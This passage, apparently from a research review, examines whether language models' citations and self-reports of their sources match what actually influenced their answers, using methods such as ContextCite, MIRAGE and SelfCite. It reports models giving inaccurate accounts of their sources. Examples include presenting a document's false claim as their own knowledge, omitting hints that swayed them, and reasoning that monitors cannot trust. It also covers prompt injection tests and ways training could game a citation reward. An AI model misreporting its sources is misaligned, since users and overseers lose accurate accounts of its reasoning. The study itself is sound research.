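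In three of the four models, copying only the question part of the cache changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while copying only the answer part changed at most 3%. This resembles the result for Llama, where the name in the question carried much of the signal. It could mean that the model records the document's relevance before it answers. But the question part includes the position from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, so it could also contain traces of how the model chose that answer.

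In a further experiment, Afendulev and colleagues calculated the average difference in part of the cache between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, then added or subtracted it while the two smaller models were answering. When the models were told to use the document but the adjustment pushed them towards memory, 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's switched to the remembered fact. When they were told to prefer memory but pushed towards the document, 85% and 73% switched. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, though they still switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document. Making the same adjustment after the answer also changed the models' reports of their sources, which is some evidence that answering and reporting aren't completely separate. But as *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out, steering a model with a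 representation doesn't establish that the unedited model uses that representation to choose its source.

Models can also report correctly by using clues in the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an earlier experiment in which models predicted how strongly their own internal states favoured a remembered fact or a contradicting claim in the prompt. A simple classifier that received only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", did about as well as the models or better. When predicting how strongly the models favoured the remembered fact, it scored 57% against 48% for Gemma 3-27B and 50% against 46% for Llama 3-70B. The models could therefore have been guessing from the names. This objection applies less to the cache experiment, where the report changed while the visible text stayed the same.

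Asking soon after the answer may also help. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six Gemma 3 and Llama models attributed items to their sources almost perfectly when each trial was separate. After a delay, they were more accurate on external items than on items they had generated themselves.

### Reasoning when the document and memory disagree

The cache experiments used open models and one-sentence documents. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether larger models' written reasoning shows which source they relied on. The eight models answered 200 PopQA questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. The count of eight treats Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended reasoning as separate models.

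For the obscure subjects, Jeripity Venkata compared two versions of the prompt. In one, the model received the document after its own earlier answer. In the other, the model received instructions to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The model's reasoning under the two prompts was almost as similar in these cases (0.784, where identical texts score 1) as in cases where the answer stayed the same (0.817). Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

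For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a document that described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. It partly accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both times it wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that people who monitor models should not rely on the argument in such reasoning. But the comparison has a serious gap on the question of sources, because the study removed phrases that report a source, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", before measuring similarity. The remaining text was mostly facts about the subject, which we would expect to stay the same whichever answer the model chose. The result shows that this background material reveals little about which source the model followed, but it does not show that the removed phrases were wrong. GPT-4o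 was the only model whose reasoning changed by a statistically reliable amount. It gave specific facts when it received the document after it had already answered, and tended to admit uncertainty when told to rely on its own knowledge.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, they gave higher ratings when they had known the fact before seeing the document, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Models were also more likely to follow the document when their confidence was lower. Claude was an exception when Jeripity Venkata combined all the prompts, because it often followed the document with high confidence even after being told to rely on its own knowledge. The models gave their ratings after writing their reasoning, so they may have based them on the text they had just written. The small correlation is weak evidence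 that models can tell whether they already knew a fact, which is only part of knowing where an answer came from.

#### Claims to know what only the document said

Some models followed the document and then presented its false claim as their own knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick, asked about The Hague and given a document that placed it in Douglas County, wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. Jeripity Venkata found that no such village exists. When asked about "Load", the same model followed a document that described it as a platform game and confirmed that such a game existed. These are the reverse of post-rationalised citations, since the model took the claim from the document but attributed it to its own knowledge.

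A program searched for such cases among the 2,263 answers that followed the document, looking for phrases such as "I know" and "from my training" near the false claim. It flagged 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's answers and between 3.6% and 6.2% of the other models'. When Jeripity Venkata checked flagged cases by hand, about 40% were false positives, often because a model had used such phrases while assessing the claim. Correcting for this lowers Llama's rate to about 9%, and a similar correction would lower the others to roughly 2% to 4%. Jeripity Venkata calls the uncorrected rates upper bounds, but the true rates could be higher, because the program could have missed claims of independent knowledge that used other words.

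### Influences that models leave out

Research on reasoning has found similar omissions when the influence is a hint instead of a document. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features such as a suggested answer could change a model's choice without appearing in its step-by-step reasoning (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the expert's supposed opinion raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When the models explained their answers afterwards, Qwen3-8B attributed its choice to the expert in 6.4% of cases, and the other three models tested did so in at most 1.8%. Eftekharizadeh notes that an explanation that omits the expert may never have drawn on the cause of the answer, or may have drawn on it without naming it.

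Models that write out their reasoning before answering provide some evidence about which of these happens. Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints towards a wrong option. When a model switched to the suggested option, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on the method. With a different classifier, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study, compared with 39% in an earlier study that used less explicit hints.

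Young then searched for words associated with the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. When the words appeared only in the reasoning, the model had processed the hint and written about it, so lack of access can't be the whole reason the answer left it out. Young describes this as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an option and didn't ask what had influenced them. The gap could be smaller when a prompt requires citations, because it then asks for sources.

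Models can depart from a source document openly or silently. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified models' reasoning about documents they were supposed to represent faithfully. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without ever mentioning that it was overriding the content.

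Training can widen the gap between what influences a model and what it reports. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded the answer, and a model could earn that reward without mentioning the hint. Many citing systems have a similar problem. For example, the training for GopherCite and for the search agents built on Qwen didn't penalise plausible citations to passages the model hadn't used.

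To reward accurate reports, a trainer has to know where an answer came from. Human raters can't tell, but the trainer could create cases with a known origin by putting invented facts in the documents. The trainer could also measure a text's influence by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers have used this second method to train models to cite.

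## ContextCite: measuring influence from outside and comparing it with the model's citations

Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT developed *ContextCite*, a method for finding which passages in the context affected a model's answer. It removes parts of the context and records how the probability of the answer changes. The method works with any language model whose probabilities the developer can read, and it doesn't use citations the model has written.

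### How ContextCite scores a sentence

ContextCite starts from a finished answer. It splits the context into sentences and makes shortened copies, usually between 32 and 256, in which each sentence has an equal chance of being kept or removed. For each copy, it calculates the probability that the model would have produced the original statement, given that copy, the question and the preceding part of the answer. The model doesn't need to write new answers for this calculation.

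Let $v_i$ be 1 if a copy keeps sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the statement with that copy. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line fits it poorly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \ln \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which have no limits, and approximate these with a linear model of the $d$ sentences:

$$\hat g(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

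The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, an estimate of how much the log-odds of the statement rise when that sentence is present. A standard procedure called LASSO finds the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j)-\hat g(v_j)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

over the $n$ copies. The second term penalises every weight that isn't zero, so LASSO keeps only the weights that clearly improve the fit. This works well because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 copies were enough to identify the two that mattered. An ordinary regression would have needed at least as many copies as sentences.

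### Two sentences with the same fact

Suppose a user asks when a footbridge opened, and the context contains three sentences:

1. The footbridge opened in 1974.
2. Walkers have used the footbridge since it opened in 1974.
3. The footbridge has green railings.

The model answers "1974". Suppose also that it didn't learn the date in training. If the context includes sentence 1, sentence 2 or both, the log-odds of the answer are 3, which is a probability of about 95%. If it includes neither, the log-odds are −3, or about 5%. Sentence 3 makes no difference.

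| Sentences kept | Actual log-odds | Estimate of the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Only 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Only 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Neither | −3 | −1.5 |

The simplest test of influence, called leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time from the full context. Removing either sentence 1 or sentence 2 leaves the log-odds at 3, because the other sentence still gives the date. Both sentences therefore score 0, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

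ContextCite does better here because some of its random copies lack both sentences. With every possible copy and no penalty, it gives sentences 1 and 2 a weight of 3 each and sentence 3 a weight of 0. But the linear model is wrong by 1.5 in every row, and its scores shrink as more sentences repeat the date. If five sentences gave the date, each would have a weight of less than 0.4, because only one random copy in 32, on average, would lack all five. With 32 copies, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none lacked all five, in which case every score would be 0.

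The model's memory of a fact acts like another copy of it, which no one can delete, as in the Berlin example. If the model also knew the footbridge's date from training, every sentence could score 0.

A low ContextCite score can be hard to interpret. In one published example, Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article and correctly answered that the politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia. The highest score for any sentence was 0.039, compared with 34.3 in an example where the model summarised a news story. The model may have already known Askin's party, or the article may have mentioned it so often that no single sentence mattered.

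Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few of the shortened copies and checking whether the scores predict the results on them. This check can reveal a bad fit, but it helps little when the probability hardly changes from copy to copy, because there is almost no variation to predict.

### How well the scores predict deletions

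Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The models answered questions about a Wikipedia article, answered HotpotQA questions that required several documents, or summarised a news story. The researchers measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured how well the scores ranked random deletions by their effect.

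With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out and three methods that need less computation, which used attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they are not a dependable substitute.

Both measures are effects of deletion, which ContextCite is meant to estimate. The results show that it estimates these effects well from few runs, but not whether a deletion effect reveals where a statement came from.

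A separate experiment provides more independent evidence by using prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides an instruction in a document to change the model's response. When an attack succeeds, the experimenter knows what caused the response. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In two tests on Phi-3-mini, with about 20 cases each, it did so 90% and 85% of the time.

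In one of the failures on Phi-3-mini, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused to discuss the topic even without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause. Nobody would cite that sentence as support for anything in the response, which shows that text can influence a response without supporting it.

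### Statements and sentences that depend on others

ContextCite can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, the first is already in place, and the model can work out the age from it. Deleting the birth year from the context therefore changes little, even though the age came indirectly from the context. Many answers build on their own earlier sentences in this way, and a program would have to follow the chain back through the answer to trace them.

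Deleting a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", "He" refers to Charlie, but it would refer to John if the middle sentence were deleted. If the model answers that Charlie visits San Francisco, deleting the middle sentence will make that answer less probable, even though the third sentence is the one that mentions the visits.

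Scoring an answer with 32 copies also takes about 32 times as much compute as writing it. However, the copies can be run in parallel, and the same runs can be used to score every statement in the answer. A user could also request scores only for answers that matter.

### MIRAGE: tracing individual words

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, a method that takes less compute. It removes the whole context once, then uses the model's internals to find the documents responsible for the answer.

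The first step finds the words in the answer that depend on the context. At each token $i$, the method compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the documents present and with them absent:

$$m_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\,i}_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P^{\,i}_{\text{no-ctx}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A token counts as context-sensitive if its KL divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

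The second step traces each sensitive token to a document. Suppose the model wrote "1974" but would have written "1982" at that point without the documents. For each token in the context, the method calculates a gradient, which measures how much a slight change to that token would alter the difference in probability between "1974" and "1982". It keeps the context tokens with the largest gradients, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence's citations are all the documents found for its sensitive tokens.

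Because both cut-offs are relative, they are poorly suited to detecting when a model answered from memory. An answer that barely depended on the documents would still usually have a few tokens that scored well above its low average, and each would receive a citation. Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold, but they needed human-labelled examples to set it. They warn that the choice of gradient method can affect how faithful the citations are. MIRAGE needs gradients, so only someone with access to a model's parameters can use it.

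Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human labels of whether each document supported a short answer, using 1,144 test examples in five languages. MIRAGE matched the annotators' labels 83.4% of the time with the relative threshold and 86.7% with the fixed one. The entailment model TRUE matched them 84.2% of the time on machine translations into English, but only 68.0% on the original texts. These figures measure agreement about support, and the test did not include citations written by the model itself.

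### Comparisons with the model's own citations

Qi and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter models answer ELI5 questions with citations. They then deleted the citation markers and ran MIRAGE on the same answers to compare its citations with the models' own. They used TRUE to check whether the cited documents supported each sentence.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ContextCite with model-written citations on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries based on long documents. Here the citations pointed to individual sentences, and GPT-4o judged whether they supported the model's statements. The table gives citation F1, which combines precision and recall.

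| Model and benchmark | Model's own citations | Citations from measured influence | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B β, ELI5 | 30.6 | 45.6 (MIRAGE) | Support, judged by TRUE |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ELI5 | 26.0 | 27.6 (MIRAGE) | Support, judged by TRUE |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LongBench-Cite | 19.7 | 68.9 (ContextCite, 256 copies) | Support, judged by GPT-4o |

Measured influence did better than the models' own citations in every row, but those citations were a weak baseline. In the ELI5 set-up, Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62.4%, and such sentences score zero. Much of the gap may therefore come from the models failing to follow the citation format. When Llama 2 did cite, its precision was 37.9, compared with 26.2 for MIRAGE.

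The figure of 19.7 for Llama 3.1 comes from an earlier paper, so the two methods probably cited sources for different answers, but the gap is still large enough to be interesting. The sentences that most affected the model's statements usually supported them, yet the model did poorly at citing supporting sentences when prompted. Its answers seem to have depended on better evidence than it could cite.

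Training can close this gap. LongCite-8B, a Llama 3.1 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on examples of citations, scored 72.0, or 73.8 when Chuang and colleagues ran it. Most of its lead over ContextCite comes from HotpotQA, where it scored 60.3 and ContextCite scored 49.2. On the other four datasets in the benchmark, their scores were within about three points of each other.

#### Attention scores against generated citations

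*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) compares model-written citations with scores based on attention, which measures how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. One of the three attention methods, AT2, is a successor to ContextCite. AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head so that the combined score predicts the effect of deleting a document. After training, it can estimate that effect without deleting anything.

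The main test used four datasets with known correct evidence and included only questions the model answered correctly. For three Llama models and the smallest of three Qwen3 models, attention-based methods found more of the evidence on average than the models' own citations. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the models' own citations did better than any other single method. On two further datasets of long documents, where entailment models judged whether the evidence supported the answer, attention-based methods did better than the models' own citations for all six models. Combining the models' citations with attention scores and a search method gave the highest average for every model.

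Larger commercial models cite much better than the small open ones. On the two datasets that required several documents, GPT-5.2's own citations included 87.0% and 93.8% of the evidence, compared with 54.3% and 61.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Buchmann and Gurevych did not test attention scores on GPT-5.2, so it is unclear whether the scores would have improved on its citations.

Attention-based methods tended to find the document that contained the answer but miss those needed for earlier steps. One example question in the paper is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another gives the date of a coup there. A reader needs both to check the answer. But if the model can identify the capital without the first document, it can answer using only the second, so an accurate measure of influence could leave out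 the first and score lower as a result.

Memory can also improve a model's score on its own citations. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need two to four facts, models cited more of the correct evidence for questions they could also answer without any documents. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected models to cite worse when they knew the answer, because they would rely less on the documents. So a score that compares citations with the known correct evidence can be highest for the answers most likely to have come from memory.

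#### What an influence yardstick would add

These comparisons test whether each kind of citation supports the model's statement or matches known evidence. They show whether measuring influence helps a reader find good evidence, but not whether the model's own citations match what influenced it.

Qi and colleagues examined cases where MIRAGE disagreed with the model's own citations. In one, Zephyr was asked to explain how a library bar code sets off an alarm. It wrote that false alarms "can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad" and cited Document 3, which says that entering a code on a keypad will stop a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing for this sentence, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document doesn't support the claim.

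MIRAGE was probably wrong about what influenced the sentence, which looks like a misreading of Document 3, where the code and the keypad both appear. A measure of influence is supposed to be better than a search for support at finding a misread source. In this case, the model's own citation was probably more accurate about where the sentence came from.

A fairly simple direct test would be to delete the passages a model cited, separately delete the same number of passages with the highest ContextCite scores, and compare how far each deletion lowers the probability of the answer. ContextCite's evaluation used this measure, but the methods it compared did not include the model's own citations. Chuang and colleagues use a similar measure as a training reward.

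If deleting the cited passages only slightly lowers the probability of the model's answer, the citations could still be faithful, since the same fact might appear elsewhere in the context or the model might remember it from training. But if deleting other passages lowers the probability much more, the citations clearly omitted something that influenced the answer.

### Ten methods for detecting answers from memory

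If a statement came from memory, a measure of influence should find little in the context that affected it. Abbas and colleagues tested this by scoring ten methods on how well each distinguished answers recalled from memory from answers based on the passages. They used the answers they had labelled by changing values in the passages.

| What the method uses | Number of methods | Mean AUROC over six models |
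|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at the disputed word, with and without the context | 2 | 0.79 |
| Probability of the whole sentence, with and without the context | 2 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Probability of the claim after removing some of the passages | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Entailment between passage and claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| A rule for choosing between memory and passages (TrustMargin) | 1 | 0.46 |

Most of the methods in the table reimplement the quantity each published system calculates. Abbas and colleagues also ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 shortened contexts per claim. It scored 0.507 (confidence interval 0.413 to 0.605), no better than chance. Removing passages one at a time scored 0.541 on the same claims.

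Abbas and colleagues suggest that deletion measures something different. Removing a passage takes away support for every possible value at once, without forcing the model to choose between them. As in the footbridge example, the probability hardly falls if other passages or the model's memory can supply the same value.

The label also measures something different from ContextCite's score, because a model that drew on a passage may still reject an implausible edit to it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that ContextCite misjudges influence, though it shows that ContextCite's scores can't predict this label. None of the methods compared was designed to predict it.

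The best methods compare the model's probabilities at the word with the disputed value. In a sentence of a dozen tokens, only one may depend on the source, so averaging over the sentence weakens the signal. MIRAGE's first step makes almost the same comparison at every token. Abbas and colleagues did not run MIRAGE, but its first step might perform similarly if applied only to the disputed word.

A working detector would not have that information. When the program had to check every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and pick the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. It picked the disputed value in 51.3% of answers, about twice as often as chance.

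#### What the model knew and what it used

The signal came almost entirely from the model's uncertainty before it received the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, uncertainty about the disputed word without any context gave an AUROC of 0.778. The change in that uncertainty when the context was added did no better, at 0.776. Uncertainty measured with the context present gave 0.501, which is about chance.

Abbas and colleagues explain that when the context includes a passage with the fact, the model is confident whether it answers from memory or from the passage, so the two kinds of answer look alike. Without the passage, the model is confident only if it can answer from memory. The detector therefore measures whether the model could answer from memory.

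But Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passages even when it could produce the original value without any passages. The AUROC fell to 0.651 on the 220 claims where it could do this. It was 0.812 on the other 205, although only six answers in that group were labelled as coming from memory.

The detector is thus weakest where it would be most useful, when the model already knew the fact. In those cases the model may or may not have drawn on the passage, and the signal is little help in telling which. If the model couldn't have known the fact, a reader has little reason to suspect post-rationalisation.

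Abbas and colleagues also tried changing the context to support a competing value, which seemed likely to test use more directly than deletion does. Only one informative version didn't repeat the edit used to create the labels, and it scored 0.656, slightly worse than two control versions. They regard separating knowing from using as an open problem.

#### Why flagging did not pay

A system could use such a detector to put a warning on suspicious citations. Abbas and colleagues calculated when this would help. Suppose a false warning costs 1 and a missed answer from memory costs $c$. If the system flags a share $b$ of all claims and a proportion $p$ of those flags are correct, each correct flag saves $c$ and each false one costs 1:

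$$\text{gain} = b\,\big(pc - (1-p)\big) = b\,\big(p(1+c) - 1\big)$$

Flagging is worthwhile only if $p > \frac{1}{1+c}$. When the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, and no model reached that level. The highest precision was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B, so 100 of its flags would have removed 45 errors and introduced 55.

The detector fails this test mainly because answers from memory are uncommon. In 1,000 answers from a model like Qwen2.5-7B, about 82 come from memory. If a detector caught 41 of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 918, or about 92 answers, only 31% of its flags would be correct, even though it ranks answers far better than chance. A system that never gave a warning would describe the origin correctly for about 92% of the claims.

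The result depends on treating the two errors as equal, which Abbas and colleagues consider unrealistic. A false warning makes a reader check a good citation, while failing to flag an answer from memory leaves the reader with a false account of its source. If the second error is counted as three times as bad, only a quarter of the flags need to be correct for flagging to be worthwhile. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it didn't help the other three models. At five to one, the reduction for Qwen2.5-14B rose to 46%, but the system had to flag 35% of the claims. Readers may start to ignore warnings if they see one on about every third claim, and the formula doesn't account for this.

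### What outside measurement still assumes

With a measure of influence, a reader doesn't have to trust the model's account of its sources. A model answering from memory can cite any passage, but citing a passage isn't enough to give it a high ContextCite score, because the score depends on how the passage affects the model's probabilities. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that the passage influenced the answer, as the prompt injection tests suggest. The passage may still have done so by triggering recall of a fact the model had already learned, or by changing how the answer was phrased.

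A low score is much harder to interpret. It can mean that the model didn't use the passage, that another passage contained the same fact, or that the model could have answered from memory. To tell these apart, a reader has to assume that the model works in much the same way when part of its context is removed, and the measurement doesn't check that assumption. For example, a model might take the date of the footbridge from the context when the date is there, and answer from memory only when it is missing.

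Readers also have to trust whoever runs the measurement. The methods need probabilities from the answering model, and MIRAGE also needs the model's gradients. Abbas and colleagues note that the most advanced closed models don't expose the probabilities their own method needs. Only the providers of those models could measure influence this way, and users would have to trust them to do it properly and report the results.

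Measuring influence can also help a model check whether the context supports its answer, but it can't replace that check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, then used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most affected each answer. They gave the same model only the top-scoring sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. Its replies predicted which answers were correct substantially better than when it checked them against the whole context.

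## SelfCite: training a model to cite the text that changes its answer

ContextCite measures influence but doesn't change the citations a model writes. Chuang and colleagues developed SelfCite, which uses the same kind of deletion to improve those citations. It gives a citation a high reward if the model's statement becomes less likely without the cited text and stays likely with only the cited text. The reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label good and bad citations.

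### How the reward works

Let $C$ be the context, split into numbered sentences. Let $r$ be a statement in the answer and $E$ the sentences the model cites for it. The first part of the reward measures necessity, which is how far the log-probability of the statement drops without the cited sentences:

$$\text{Drop}(E) = \log p(r\mid C) - \log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

The second part measures sufficiency, which is how well the log-probability holds up when the context contains only the cited sentences:

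$$\text{Hold}(E) = \log p(r\mid E) - \log p(r\mid C)$$

The reward is their sum, in which the terms for the full context cancel:

$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log p(r\mid E) - \log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in place throughout. Because of the cancellation, the reward depends only on how likely the statement is in the two shortened contexts, not on how likely it was in the context where the model wrote it.

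Suppose a long report gives the opening date of a footbridge in one sentence, and the date wasn't in the model's training data. The model writes "The footbridge opened in 1974." Citation A points to the sentence with the date, and citation B points to a sentence about the railings. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Citation | Full context | Only the cited text | Without the cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
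|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (date) | −1.0 | −1.2 | −6.0 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| B (railings) | −1.0 | −6.3 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −5.3 | −5.2 |

Repetition in the context affects this reward, as it does other deletion tests. If two sentences give the date, citing only one earns a reward of about 0, while citing both earns nearly the full reward. SelfCite therefore rewards citing every copy of a fact, which makes citations longer.

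### From choosing citations to training on them

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model. The simplest use of the reward is to choose among several citations. The model first writes a complete answer with citations, then generates ten alternative citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average. The system keeps the citation with the highest reward and leaves the statement unchanged. It rejects citations longer than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence.

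In one published example, the model summarised a government report on privacy law, and one of its statements drew on three sentences. The model's first citation missed one of the three, included an irrelevant sentence, and received a reward of 0.547. The highest-scoring alternative cited exactly the right three, but its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.578. A citation that missed two of the three sentences still received 0.375.

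Choosing citations this way takes extra computation for every answer, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to write the better citations directly. For 2,000 pairs of documents and questions, they made two versions of the answer, one with the original citations and one with the highest-scoring ones. They then used a training procedure called SimPO to make the second version more probable relative to the first.

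The preferred citations tended to be longer, so the model could have learned to cite more text without choosing it any better. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences. Without this padding, training lowered the HotpotQA score from 64.1 to 60.5, and the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. With it, the score rose to 71.5. But even with padding, when they trained on 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000, citations averaged 195.2 tokens and the score fell back to 64.4.

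### What the gain of 5.3 points measures

The table gives citation F1, averaged over the five datasets in LongBench-Cite.

| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Trained with rewards from an entailment model | 75.0 |
| SelfCite, best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| SelfCite, preference training | 77.9 |
| SelfCite, preference training and best of ten | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's citations feature, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 |

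Using both methods raised the score by 5.3 points. That brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to Claude's commercial citation feature, which runs on a much larger model. Claude's lead comes from DuReader, a Chinese question dataset, where it scored 93.2 and SelfCite scored 80.3. On the other four datasets, Claude averaged 78.3 and SelfCite 78.8.

LongBench-Cite measures whether the cited text supports a statement, not whether it influenced what the model wrote. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, describes the scoring. GPT-4o gives each statement 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on whether the cited text supports it fully, partly or not at all, then checks whether each citation is relevant.

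Chuang and colleagues claim more than this benchmark can show. They hold that a citation should point to the text a model "actually uses", and describe their training as teaching the model to cite that text. The gain of 5.3 points shows that the citations became better evidence for the reader. To show that the citations also more accurately identify the text that influenced the model's answers, they would need to run a deletion test on its citations before and after training.

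The results suggest that a citation's influence on the answer is a useful guide to whether it supports the answer. On HotpotQA, choosing among the ten citations by Drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by Hold alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8. Choosing the longest citation gave only 65.1, so length explains little of the gain. The preference-trained version also scored higher than the version trained with an entailment model's rewards, even though an entailment model judges support directly.

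*Reading Citations from Attention* reports even higher scores on the benchmark, from 82.7 to 86.4 depending on the model, without training any model to cite. The method records which source sentences a single attention head attends to as the model writes each clause, and cites those sentences. But the head was chosen because its attention best matched source sentences similar in meaning to the clause. This favors sentences likely to support the clause, so the high scores don't show that the citations identify what influenced the answer.

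### Trusting the model's probabilities

SelfCite rewards a citation only if the cited text affects the probability of the statement, so a plausible-looking citation isn't enough. Chuang and colleagues found that choosing citations by this effect helped, but choosing the citation the model considered most probable slightly lowered F1 on HotpotQA, from 64.1 to 63.4.

Like other measures of influence, the reward can favour a source that the model misread. Citing that source would lower the score on LongBench-Cite, because the source doesn't support the statement, but the citation would help a careful reader find the cause of the error.

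In the best-of-ten version of SelfCite, the system measures the effect of the cited text on each statement before it displays the answer. After preference training, the model writes citations without this measurement. They are again the model's own reports, and the reader has to trust that what it learned from 2,000 examples carries over to the present question. A developer could check this by computing the reward for a sample of the trained model's citations.

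Training against a measurement can also make the measurement less reliable. The risk is small in SelfCite's preference training, because both versions of an answer contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 before training to 69.8 after. Chuang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, which would reward the model for answers it writes during training, could improve the results further. But a model trained that way could also raise its reward by changing its statements. For example, it could copy a source sentence almost word for word, which would make the statement very likely with that sentence in the context and unlikely without it.

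#### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the model learned the date of the footbridge in training. It will then give "1974" a high probability whatever the context contains, and the invented figures might look like this:

| Citation | Only the cited text | Without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (date) | −1.1 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| B (railings) | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| None | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

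Citation A still wins, but its lead over B has shrunk from 10 to 0.6. With a gap that small, an irrelevant sentence could win by making the statement's wording slightly more likely.

The last row shows a more serious problem. If the model answered from memory, citing nothing would be accurate. But SelfCite compares citations only with one another, so it prefers a sentence that slightly raises the probability to no citation. Preference training would then teach the model to cite the sentence with the date as if the statement had come from it, which is post-rationalisation.

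A minimum score for citing would help, and Chuang and colleagues used one in another experiment. They generated 11,000 training examples by running ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers and citing only sentences that scored at least 1.5. But they discarded any answer in which more than 30% of the statements had no citation, because they wanted examples that clearly depended on the context. This removed many examples that could have taught the model to leave statements from memory uncited. A minimum score would also wrongly remove some citations, since a low score doesn't prove that the model answered from memory.

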